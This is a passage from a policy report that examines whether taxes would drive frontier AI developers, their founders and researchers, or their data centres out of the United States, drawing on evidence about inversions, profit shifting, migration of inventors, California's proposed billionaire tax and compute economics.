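A company whose inversion fails can come under foreign ownership instead. Of the ten companies that announced inversions in 2014 before the Treasury's new rules, six never completed them, and three of those six ended up with foreign owners, which had a similar effect on their tax. The Congressional Budget Office expects foreign takeovers to move more economic activity out of the United States than inversions do, because Americans no longer control the company. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the concern applies to AI. A developer that adopts an Irish parent but keeps its American owners would probably change less than one that sells itself to a foreign buyer.

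Inversions show that a company can cut its tax bill by more than a third, from 29 to 18 per cent of earnings, without moving its staff. But this evidence does not prove that tax has no effect on real investment. The office deliberately left out companies that respond to tax by building in low-tax countries, which it says can significantly affect production at home. Inversions are also a selective sample, because a company that wants to move its factory does not need to change its legal home first.

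### How companies shift profit

A company can also keep its American parent and move only its profit, by setting the prices its subsidiaries charge each other so that more of the profit is reported in low-tax countries. Tax law requires the subsidiaries to use the price that unrelated companies would agree on, but a product that nobody else sells may have no comparable price.

Intellectual property suits this well. Suppose a developer trains a model in California and sells an Irish subsidiary the right to offer it outside the United States. If the right is worth $8 billion but the subsidiary pays only $2 billion, $6 billion of profit has left the American accounts. It will appear in Ireland over the following years, as the subsidiary sells access to customers in Europe and Asia. At tax rates of 21 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in Ireland, the group saves $360 million without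 moving any researchers out of California. To challenge the price, the American tax office would have to show that $2 billion was too little, perhaps for a model that could be out of date within a year.

In *Taxation and AI*, Kasy (2025) says it is unclear where the "production" of AI occurs, and warns that companies can invent prices for data and algorithms to shift profits between countries. A model might be coded in London, trained in Texas and sold in Japan, so it is easy to argue about where the profit was earned.

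Companies do not report how much profit they shift, so economists infer it. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman compare the profits and wages of foreign-owned companies with those of local ones. For example, if local companies in a low-tax country make 40 cents of profit for each dollar of wages and foreign-owned ones make $5, the extra $4.60 probably came from other countries. This method would work less well for frontier developers. They may eventually make enormous profits with few employees, so a high ratio of profit to wages would be weaker evidence of profit shifting.

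Ireland is the clearest current example. Foreign multinationals, most of them American, booked just under $300 billion of profit there in 2025, according to *The U.S. Corporate Tax Base That Now Resides in Ireland* (Setser and Weilandt, 2026). Microsoft booked over 80 per cent of its $62.5 billion international profit in Ireland in its 2026 financial year. It paid $6.5 billion in tax to Ireland, slightly more than the $6.25 billion it paid to the US Treasury. Ireland attracts companies with its low tax rate and by letting them deduct the cost of intellectual property they buy from their own affiliates.

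Setser and Weilandt add that American companies largely developed this intellectual property in the United States. So a tax difference moved tens of billions of dollars of Microsoft's profit, but not most of the research that earned it. This is probably the most relevant precedent for AI, because Microsoft is a large AI company and its main products, like AI, are software.

Companies can also move profit back. Alphabet and Nvidia returned their intellectual property to the United States a few years ago, perhaps partly because of the 2017 tax law. The law let companies deduct 37.5 per cent of their estimated foreign income from intangible assets held in America, which cut the tax on that income to about 13 per cent, below the 15 per cent that Ireland now charges large companies. If Congress had raised the basic rate to 31 per cent and kept the deduction, the tax would have been about 19 per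 cent, above Ireland's rate. A new tax on AI profit could therefore send some intellectual property back to Ireland, at least in the accounts.

### When profit takes the factory with it

Drug companies have moved production abroad as well as profits. Apple and Microsoft mainly shift the profit on their foreign sales, but most of the six largest American drug companies also try to shift the profit on sales to Americans. Setser and Weilandt say this has generally required making the active ingredients of their most profitable drugs abroad. AbbVie, for instance, reported a loss of $3.5 billion in the United States and a profit of $10 billion elsewhere, even though the big drug companies generally make most of their sales to Americans.

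The factories in Ireland are real. In early 2025 Eli Lilly, fearing new American tariffs, rushed to produce the active ingredient of its diabetes drug Mounjaro at its Irish plants. Lilly paid $6.6 billion of tax in Ireland that year and $3.3 billion in the United States, though the rush made the Irish figure unusually high.

Software and drug companies respond differently because they have to do different things to get the lower rate. Companies will just move contracts if that is enough, but if they also have to move production, some will build a factory, provided the saving is large enough. This is an example of the point by Bares and colleagues that stopping profit shifting gives companies more reason to relocate real work.

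The data centre that answers users' queries is probably an AI developer's closest equivalent to a drug factory. A tax rule that required real activity in Ireland might lead a developer to run its models there while still training them in America. This would be a much smaller change than moving frontier development, but it would still matter for safety because the developer would have to store a copy of the weights in another country and protect it from theft.

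### Do AI developers have profit to shift?

OpenAI made no profit in 2025. Stan puts its revenue that year at $13 billion and its spending at $34 billion, and TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports the resulting $21 billion loss.

Anthropic is closer. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, although its revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. The company attributed the loss to $5 billion of compute bought at short notice, which costs far more than compute under long contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without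 the non-cash charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but mostly because accounting rules required it to record a loss as notes that investors could convert into shares became more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable and points to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months. None of these figures is its taxable profit, but they suggest that the claim that specialist developers make no profit will soon be out of date.

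For now, booking profits in a lower-tax country would save little. If Anthropic had owed tax on its whole operating profit for the second quarter, booking all of it in a country with a 15 per cent rate instead of a 21 per cent rate would have saved about $58 million, compared with operating expenses of $10.6 billion that quarter. A slightly lower price for compute would have saved it more.

This could change quickly. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and it can hardly afford this unless its business grows much larger. If it made $50 billion a year outside the United States, the same six-point difference would be worth $3 billion a year.

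A developer that expects such profits has a reason to move its intellectual property early. Selling the rights to a foreign subsidiary creates a taxable gain, which is smallest before the rights become valuable. A company can also generally use past losses to reduce the tax on that gain, and OpenAI has large losses. So a developer's lack of profit today is little evidence that it will book its profit at home in 2030.

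An inversion would be harder to arrange cheaply. American shareholders who exchange their shares for shares in the new parent generally owe capital gains tax as if they had sold them. The Congressional Budget Office notes a suggestion that inversions become more common in downturns because low share prices mean smaller gains. Early investors in Anthropic have very large gains, and the company has also just listed its shares in New York, on November 19. A lack of current profit would not rule out an inversion, however. Marples and Gravelle point out that a company may invert even if it doesn't currently expect to pay American tax, and cite the banana company Chiquita.

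It is less clear where the developers hold their intellectual property today. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company's legal home as Delaware and its main offices as San Francisco. Anthropic also has staff in Dublin, who received share awards worth €8.4 million, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026). But a Dublin office can sell to European customers without owning any rights in the models, so a growing Irish payroll is not by itself evidence of profit shifting, and it is even weaker evidence that research is leaving California.

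### Leaving Delaware

Companies can also change their legal home within the United States. Most large American companies are registered in Delaware, wherever they operate. According to Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*, a company once needed the consent of every shareholder to leave Delaware, but since 2022 a simple majority has been enough. Tesla and SpaceX have since moved their registration to Texas, and Dropbox and the investment firm Pershing Square have moved theirs to Nevada. Meta was reportedly considering Texas.

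Reincorporating in another state changes which state's law governs disputes between a company and its shareholders. The company doesn't have to move any engineers or servers, and its federal corporate tax doesn't change because its parent company is still American. Delaware can lose revenue when companies leave, since about a third of its revenue comes from taxes on companies registered there.

These moves confirm that companies can easily change their legal home when the law allows it. They are weak evidence that AI developers would leave the country, because moving between states triggers neither section 7874 nor the capital gains tax that comes with an inversion. They are also not really evidence about tax rises, because the companies left for a corporate law they preferred, or at least corporate law is what changed most for them.

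Inference Magazine expects AI to make companies in general more mobile, because AI systems can do a growing share of the work and can run in any data centre. The magazine accepts that headquarters, managers, shareholders and the need to do business in major markets still limit a company's ability to move. A frontier developer that replaced staff with AI would depend less on where its staff live, but it would need even more computing power and so depend more on where it can get it.

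### Lost revenue and lost oversight

Suppose a developer set up an Irish parent company and booked half its profit in Dublin. The US Treasury would lose tax revenue, but the researchers would still be in San Francisco and the chips in Virginia, and the original American company would still exist as a subsidiary. A safety law that applied to training runs or data centres in the United States would cover the same activities and sites as before, and inspectors checking how the company protected its weights would go to the same building.

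The lost revenue is also small for a national budget. Before the 2017 law, the Congressional Budget Office projected that further inversions and profit shifting would reduce corporate tax revenue in 2027 by about 2.5 per cent, or $12 billion. A safety regulator would cost far less than that, and Congress could pay for one from other taxes. So lost tax matters for fairness and for what the government can afford, but it does not loosen any safety rule.

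A company's legal home could still affect safety, for example through government contracts. American law restricts some agencies from buying from inverted companies and bars the Department of Homeland Security from doing so at all. A developer that inverted might lose this business, and the government would then have one less way to influence it.

A company that adopts a foreign parent could also change the law that governs its board, and with it the directors' duties, without moving its researchers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, generally elects most of the directors. If Anthropic adopted a foreign parent,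 these arrangements would need an equivalent under foreign law, and shareholders might use the change to weaken them.

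## Do founders and researchers leave when taxes rise?

A company can reorganize under an Irish parent company without moving its researchers, but it can move its research only if enough of them agree to go. Taxes may also lead individual founders and researchers to leave while the company stays. Economists have studied whether taxes cause athletes, inventors, scientists and billionaires to move, and they find that some groups hardly respond while others respond strongly.

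Most studies report an elasticity, which here means the percentage change in the number of people living somewhere when the share of income they keep after tax changes by 1 per cent. If the tax rate on top earners rises from 40 to 46 per cent, they keep 54 cents of each dollar instead of 60, or 10 per cent less. With an elasticity of 1, about 10 per cent fewer of them would live there.

### Inventors and scientists

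*Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) used patent records to follow inventors from eight rich countries between 1977 and 2000. It ranked them by how often later patents cited their work and called the top 1 per cent superstars. A country that raises taxes may be less attractive for other reasons, such as a recession, so the study compared superstars with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year, who faced the same economy but were less likely to earn enough to pay the top rate.

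The elasticity was about 0.03 for superstars in their home country and about 1 for foreign superstars. With the tax rise in the example, a country would therefore lose 10 per cent of its foreign superstars but only 0.3 per cent of its own. Inventors who had worked for multinationals responded more than others. But they responded much less to tax in a country where their employer did a large share of its research, as is the case for most researchers at American AI developers.

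Foreigners also respond to tax cuts aimed at them. In 1992 Denmark introduced a flat income tax of 30 per cent for highly paid foreign workers, who would otherwise have faced a top rate of 68 per cent. *Taxation and Migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of foreigners above the pay threshold more than doubled relative to the number just below it, an elasticity of about 1.6. Footballers account for some of the increase. The number of eligible foreigners rose more than fivefold in sports and entertainment but less than doubled in other industries.

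The most worrying result for the United States is that after its 1986 tax cut, the number of foreign superstar inventors there grew much faster than in a weighted mix of other countries. This implies an elasticity above 3. A tax rise might drive away fewer inventors than the cut attracted, because people who have already settled in a country have more reason to stay, but it could still deter new arrivals.

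Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, used patents from 1976 to 2010 to track moves between American states by "star scientists", those in the top 5 per cent by number of patents over the previous ten years. When scientists in one state could keep 1 per cent more of their income relative to another state, the net flow of stars from the other state rose by 1.8 per cent in the long run. The number of stars living in the state then grew by 0.4 per cent a year until relative taxes changed again. By this estimate, New York gained about three star scientists a year by cutting its top income tax rate from 7.5 to 6.85 per cent in 2006, or 2.6 per cent of its total over a decade.

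Their results on company taxes support the idea that the tax base matters more than the rate. State corporate taxes affected where private-sector scientists lived but not where academics did. These taxes also had no effect in states that tax a company only according to its sales there, because moving scientists out of such a state doesn't lower the company's tax bill.

### Why foreigners move more, and why state borders matter less

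Foreigners leave at a higher rate than natives partly because there are fewer of them, so the same number of departures is a larger share of the group. Suppose a country has 900 top researchers of its own and 100 from abroad, and nine of each leave after a tax rise. The country has lost 9 per cent of the foreigners but only 1 per cent of the natives. Natives also tend to have family nearby and speak the language. Foreigners have already shown they are willing to move, and many could either go home or move to a third country.

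People move more easily within a country because they need no visa and can often keep the same employer. Small places also lose people more easily than large ones, since more of the alternatives lie outside their borders. Kleven and colleagues note that the largest responses come mostly from Denmark, Spanish regions, Swiss cantons and American states, and that the elasticity would be zero for a territory that covered the whole world economy. The evidence is mixed even within the United States, where one study in their review estimates an elasticity of only 0.1 for millionaires moving between states.

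We can't compare Moretti and Wilson's 1.8 directly with the 0.03 for inventors at home, because 1.8 describes the flow of movers and 0.03 describes the number of residents. But their estimate implies that for each 1 per cent rise in after-tax income, a state would gain about 4 per cent more star scientists over ten years. Applying a figure like that to a federal tax would greatly exaggerate how many Americans would leave.

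Citizenship widens the difference further. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American founder who could avoid a California tax by moving to Florida would still owe a federal one after moving to Dubai. Founders could give up their citizenship, but they would owe tax on all their unrealised gains, currently at 23.8 per cent. Someone with $10 billion of such gains would owe about $2.4 billion. A founder who is a citizen of almost any other country could escape its wealth tax just by emigrating.

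People also weigh tax against everything else that makes a place attractive. Between 2009 and 2015, highly paid foreigners made up 0.3 per cent of the population in Belgium, where the top tax rate was 75 per cent, and 0.01 per cent in Bulgaria, where it was 25 per cent. Jobs and colleagues can outweigh a very large difference in tax. For the same reason, California has long had many scientists despite its high taxes.

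### Taxes on wealth

A wealth tax might affect founders more than an income tax would, because most of a founder's fortune is usually in unsold shares. When every Spanish region except Madrid introduced a wealth tax, the number of wealthy taxpayers in Madrid rose by 7.5 per cent relative to the other regions. That implies that a region loses 8 to 10 per cent of its taxable wealth for each percentage point of annual wealth tax. Some of these taxpayers probably didn't move, since people with a second home in Madrid could claim to live there.

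A study of Swiss cantons found that each extra percentage point of wealth tax reduced reported wealth by 43 per cent. Only about a quarter of that reduction came from people moving, so migration again reduced reported wealth by about 10 per cent per point.

Both figures are for millionaires moving within a country. They may also be a poor guide to how founders behave, because most European wealth taxes exempted a business if its owner helped to manage it. In the United States, a state estate tax reduces the number of billionaires on the Forbes 400 list who die in that state by 35 per cent. Younger billionaires respond less, perhaps because they are still running their companies.

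Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) collect these estimates in *California Billionaires* and calculate that a state could lose about 21 per cent of the wealth it hoped to tax if it announced a one-time 5 per cent tax well in advance. California's campaigners tried to prevent this by giving billionaires very little time to leave.

### California's billionaire tax

In the autumn of 2025, a health workers' union proposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the worldwide wealth of California's billionaires, mostly to replace federal money for health care. It would apply to those living in the state on January 1, 2026, about five weeks after the final text appeared. It would exempt most pensions and any homes or other property they held directly. Taxpayers could spread the payments over five years. The measure became Proposition 40 on the November 2026 ballot.

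Opponents predicted that founders would leave and that their companies would grow elsewhere. In January the Tax Foundation warned of "an exodus of founders and investors" and a loss of jobs and start-ups (quoted in Reason, 2026).

By March, news outlets had widely reported that six of California's 214 billionaires had left before the deadline, according to Munis's *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax* (2026). Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin and investor Peter Thiel went to Miami, car-loan magnate Don Hankey to Las Vegas, and former Uber chief executive Travis Kalanick to Texas. Director Steven Spielberg moved to New York, though his representative said he had long planned to. Together, the six would have owed $27 billion of the $100 billion the tax was projected to raise.

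Page and Brin account for about $25 billion of that. Fewer than 3 per cent of the billionaires left, but about a quarter of the expected revenue depended on whether the two had really moved. An average elasticity is therefore of little use when a tax falls on so few people.

Boll and colleagues doubt that Brin had given up his California residency. He reportedly split his time between Nevada and California and still worked in person at Google's parent, Alphabet, in Silicon Valley, so the state would probably have counted him as a resident. They think Page had a better case for being a nonresident. Critics associated with the Hoover Institution accepted that all six billionaires had left and assumed that many more had left quietly or would leave. Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* explains their early estimate.

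| Estimate | Who or what escapes the tax | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Boll and colleagues, main estimate | 10% of billionaires' wealth | $104 billion |
| Boll and colleagues, with departures | Page, Thiel, Hankey and Kalanick as well | $89 billion |
| Liberty Lens, known departures | Six people who publicly left | $67.5 billion |
| Liberty Lens, main estimate | Unannounced and predicted departures as well | About $40 billion |

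The two sides started from different totals. The critics used an earlier measure of billionaires' wealth and excluded housing, while Boll and colleagues used their wealth on July 1, after share prices had risen. Brin alone accounts for about $12 billion of the gap between the middle two rows.

The critics also subtracted the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay. They expected the state to lose a net $24.7 billion on average, and to lose money in 71 per cent of their simulations. Boll and colleagues reply that the critics treat billionaires as if they expected to pay 5 per cent every year. They estimate that California's billionaires pay the state only about $3 billion a year in income tax, or 0.2 per cent of their wealth. If a quarter of them moved away but still owed the one-time tax, the lost income tax would take a century to cancel out the revenue from that tax.

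Saez was not neutral, since he gave the campaign unpaid advice and the California Budget & Policy Center calls him an author of the measure. His side has better data on what the richest founders pay, because it comes from their companies' filings. But the critics were right to question whether the tax would happen only once. The measure would have permanently removed a limit in the state constitution on taxing assets such as shares, and California had already extended a 2012 income tax rise that was meant to be temporary. A founder deciding where to live for the next twenty years would reasonably consider later taxes too.

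Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent. The union plans to try again in 2028, but a rival measure banning future wealth taxes was narrowly ahead in the count on November 9. Billionaires had spent $378 million to defeat Proposition 40, according to Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (2026). Brin alone gave more than $100 million to the opposing campaign, as ABC News reported in *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). That is roughly 1 per cent of what he would have owed. For the owners of a frontier developer, fighting a tax may be far cheaper than paying it or moving.

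### Did any company follow its owners?

No frontier developer followed its owners out of California. Alphabet's headquarters stayed in Silicon Valley, and Brin apparently continued to work there. The closest case was Craft Ventures, David Sacks's investment firm, which moved to Austin when he left the state. An investment firm has few employees and no laboratory, so it is much easier to move than an AI developer.

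Meta, by contrast, made a deal to keep its founder in California. According to some reports in early 2026, Mark Zuckerberg had already left the state, but in September he was still telling the board that he might sell his home in Palo Alto. In October he committed to stay in California for eight years unless unforeseen circumstances made it sensible to leave. In return, Meta let him sell some of a new class of non-voting shares, worth 10 per cent of his economic stake, so that he could pay a tax of over $11 billion without losing control of the company (ABC News, *Zuckerberg makes deal with Meta to help him pay billionaire tax*, 2026). Meta evidently placed a high value on having its chief executive live near its headquarters.

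Investment didn't leave California either. The state's start-ups received an average of 47.7 per cent of American start-up investment from 2006 to 2024, 60.3 per cent in 2025 and 81.6 per cent in the first half of 2026, after the tax proposal. Anthropic raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February, even though a higher valuation would have increased the tax on any billionaire shareholders living in California.

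The AI boom continued despite the threat of the tax, but we can't tell from these figures what would have happened without that threat. A few very large deals by Anthropic and OpenAI explain most of the rise, and voters rejected the tax before anyone had to pay it. Founders who leave for Miami are still in the United States, so California's experience is very weak evidence about whether they would leave the country.

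### What AI researchers might do

The main proposals for taxing AI companies wouldn't directly tax researchers' salaries. Senator Sanders's equity levy would still affect many AI researchers' pay, because they receive part of it in shares. Emigrating wouldn't recover the loss on shares they already hold, so that loss gives them no reason to leave.

Future pay matters more, because the levy would also double the cost of paying people in shares. If the company responded by halving its share grants, a researcher who received half their pay in shares would lose a quarter of their income. In a laboratory with 500 foreign and 500 American researchers paid this way, the elasticities for superstar inventors imply that about 125 of the foreigners would leave the country or never come, and about four of the Americans would leave.

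This estimate is probably too high. Researchers could avoid the loss most easily by joining a local start-up that was too small for the levy, an option that inventors who left high-tax countries didn't have. A developer could also raise salaries to keep its best people. On the other hand, the inventor study doesn't include China or India, where many AI researchers were born, and its data end in 2000. Researchers from those countries now have more good jobs to return to than inventors did then.

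The number of foreigners therefore matters more than the total number of researchers. Roughly a quarter of Americans working in innovation and entrepreneurship are immigrants, according to research cited by Akcigit and colleagues, and the proportion at AI developers is probably higher. A large share of top AI researchers first studied in China, which supports this, though some of them never left the country.

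Founders and researchers can move in response to taxes only if immigration rules allow it. Russian inventors could rarely emigrate before the Soviet Union collapsed. Afterwards, the best inventors tended to choose countries with lower top tax rates than the less successful ones did. A country can therefore attract AI researchers with easier visas, lower taxes or both. By 2020, at least eight European countries offered foreigners tax breaks, including a flat 24 per cent rate in Spain and an exemption for 30 per cent of income in the Netherlands.

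Visas can also keep people from moving. A foreign researcher waiting for permanent residence in the United States has a strong reason to stay until it is granted, and an American who wants to work in London needs a British visa. Making it harder for foreign researchers to stay in the United States could drive more of them out than any AI tax proposed so far.

Employees can move abroad more easily if their company has offices in several countries, because they can transfer without changing jobs. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, OpenAI is expanding in Dublin, and Anthropic is expanding in London. A company with several sites can also shift its research gradually by hiring more people at one and fewer at another. Moretti and Wilson found that American companies did this between states. When a state's corporate tax cut let companies keep 10 per cent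 more of their profit, the share of the average company's star scientists who worked there rose by 0.7 percentage points. That is a small change for a large tax cut, but companies could make it without relocating any employees.

DeepMind also shows that a laboratory's owner and its research can be in different countries. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind has kept its main base in London since. A foreign company that buys a laboratory to get its researchers has good reason to let them stay where they are.

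### If AI does more of the research

All of this evidence comes from a time when people did the research. Inference Magazine expects AI to make companies more mobile, as container shipping did for manufacturers. If AI systems could develop hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results as well as the best scientists, a company would no longer need to be near those scientists.

The magazine mentions several obstacles that might still keep scientific research from moving. Existing institutions would have the practical know-how at first, universities have specialised equipment, and building a new laboratory is inconvenient. These obstacles are weaker for AI research than for biology. AI researchers do experiments on computers, and a company can copy its code and weights to another country. If its AI systems had also learned the practical know-how, the company could copy that too.

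Automation could make the remaining people easier or harder to move. A developer might need to persuade only 50 researchers to relocate instead of 2,000, and it could afford to pay each of them a fortune. But if those 50 decided what thousands of AI systems worked on, losing even five of them could seriously harm the developer.

Under the earlier rule, a developer facing a 31 per cent profit tax gains by moving only if it would lose less than about 19 per cent of its value in the move. Suppose it would lose 15 per cent because some researchers refused to come, and another 10 per cent because of delays in getting compute. The total of 25 per cent is above the limit, so the company stays. If automation cut the loss from researchers to 5 per cent, the total would fall to 15 per cent and the company would have a reason to leave.

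But if the extra compute for the AI systems raised delay losses from 10 to 15 per cent, the total would be 20 per cent and the company would stay. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why automation helps a developer leave only if the compute is easier to replace abroad than the researchers were.

There is little sign so far that automation is spreading AI companies out. California's share of start-up investment is growing, which suggests the opposite, but this is weak evidence because companies based there can spend the money on data centres anywhere. A clearer sign of dispersal would be a developer opening a major research site in a place with plenty of electricity and chips but few AI researchers.

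If AI research were automated, safety rules might have more influence on where developers go. Inference Magazine expects companies that depend less on skilled workers to choose locations for their available compute, cheap electricity and "pro-innovation" regulation. A country with lax rules but few researchers has little to offer a frontier developer today, but it would then mainly need enough chips and power.

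## Can the chips, data centres and data be moved?

Few countries have enough chips and power to host a frontier developer. Only 32 have the kind of data centre that advanced AI development requires, and more than 150 have none, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). (The ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications.)

The United States has by far the most AI compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chips through customs records, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up there, and about 10 per cent in China. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

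AI chips differ so much that researchers usually count them in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. If Epoch's shares apply to that total, countries other than the United States and China have about 3 million. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It would have needed more than half of those countries' AI chip capacity to move all its work there.

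The five largest known sites are all American. Epoch AI estimated their size in late November from satellite images, permits and company statements:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing | Compute (millions of H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1.48 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.82 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.02 |
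| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 0.77 |

The five largest AI data centres under construction are also American, led by a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About 80 per cent of these power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure. The ranking leaves out projects that companies have announced but not started, so it probably omits many foreign ones.

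OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and building the same capacity abroad would cost somewhere between $50 billion and $110 billion. The low end is based on an estimate, reported by TechSpot, that Prometheus cost $18 billion when it drew about 691 MW, or $26 billion per gigawatt. The high end is based on OpenAI's plans for its Stargate programme, which according to Quartz (2026) were for about 7 gigawatts at over $400 billion, or about $57 billion per gigawatt. The two estimates may not count the same things.

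### Moving old chips and placing new ones

A company could ship the chips from an American data centre abroad, but it would earn nothing from them for about six months, even if an empty building with enough power were available. Removal and shipping would take about a month. Epoch AI allows another 150 days from the completion of a data centre's roof to its first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network.

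*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, estimates that a 100 MW data centre full of recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. If moving the chips took six months, the owner would lose about $1.2 billion in income, or $12 billion for a gigawatt site. Companies replace these chips every three to six years, so the move would also use up between a twelfth and a sixth of their working lives. Hardly any tax on a data centre would be large enough to justify the move.

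But the chips already in America will soon be a small part of what companies have. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If the total stock grows at that rate, today's chips will provide 40 per cent of the world's AI compute in one year and 16 per cent in two. If every new chip were installed abroad from tomorrow and every existing chip stayed where it is, the American share would fall from 72 per cent to 29 per cent in one year and 12 per cent in two.

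A tax could not quickly move data centres abroad, because most of the large sites due to open in the next two years are already under construction. The largest take under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A tax that Congress passed now would mainly affect where companies built the data centres that open around 2029.

The purpose of the new data centres also matters. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to put them together with very fast connections. To answer users' queries, a developer can run separate copies of the finished model in many places, including medium-sized foreign data centres.

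In 2025, OpenAI used about as much compute to serve users as it did for research and training. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments are usually much smaller than a final run, so a developer could send many of them abroad as well. A growing foreign share of a company's compute would therefore not prove that it had moved its largest training runs.

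### Landlords and suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic could not move most of the chips they use, because they rent them. Their suppliers include Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, all American companies. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's total. Some suppliers also compete with their customers, and SpaceX rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google.

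Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States, according to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. A developer that moved its headquarters to Dublin would probably still rent from these companies, so it would still pay an American data-centre tax through its rent.

Developers could also rent compute from smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as Nebius and Nscale, or from projects that foreign governments support. These projects accounted for about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and companies rather than states appear to own most of them. Epoch AI also notes that frontier developers don't use most of the world's AI compute. The five largest used about 6 million of the 17 million H100 equivalents, so a developer could in principle outbid other customers abroad. But this would be expensive,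 as Anthropic found when it spent $5 billion on compute at short notice, and a large enough foreign site might not be available.

A developer that built its own data centres would still depend on chip suppliers. Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei) supply most AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and one Taiwanese foundry makes nearly all of the advanced ones. Sending a new chip from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi is no harder than sending it to Texas, so a developer that moved abroad with its suppliers' consent could expand there fairly easily. Without that consent, it would struggle to replace even broken chips.

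Huawei is the only one of the five designers based outside the United States, and it makes far too few chips to replace those of the other four. Epoch expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent as much compute as Colossus 2.

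Smuggling could not supply a frontier developer. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute but well under half of what OpenAI alone was using.

### What decides where the next data centre goes

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States it would be worth roughly $10 billion. They changed one condition at a time and found that delay affected the value most. One Wall Street analyst told them that "power rules everything right now", regardless of its cost.

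They did not test the new federal taxes, but their results allow a rough estimate. In their model, 5 per cent more revenue raises the data centre's value by 8.5 per cent. If losing revenue lowers the value at the same rate, a 3 per cent tax on gross receipts would lower it by about 5.1 per cent. They also assume that American electricity costs 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so Representative Salinas's one-cent tax would raise that price by about 13 per cent.

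| Change | Loss of value | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million | 12 months |
| Receipts tax of 3% (rough estimate) | $510 million | 11 months |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 8 or 9 months |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million | 6 months |
| Upfront deduction for equipment ends | $61 million | 1 month |
| Electricity tax of 1 cent (rough estimate) | $59 million | 1 month |

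The two smallest taxes would hardly affect where a company builds. A site takes 42 months from approval to first operation in Germany and 24 in the United States, so no company would choose Germany to avoid a tax burden equivalent to a one-month delay.

The tax on receipts is more serious than its low rate suggests, because it takes a share of revenue before costs are deducted. In the model, the United States is the second most attractive of the ten countries, but a one-year delay drops it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A 3 per cent receipts tax would have nearly the same effect. Senator Wyden's staff proposed a rate in this range, so it matters a great deal that they did not decide how to treat foreign data centres. But while compute is scarce, operators might pass most of the tax on to customers and lose much less.

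These figures are all tentative, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues relied mainly on public data and their hypothetical site is less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2. Getting its computing power a year late would also cost a frontier developer much more than 5 per cent of its value, because its models would fall behind those of its rivals, so the study probably understates how much frontier developers care about speed.

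### Local opposition in the United States

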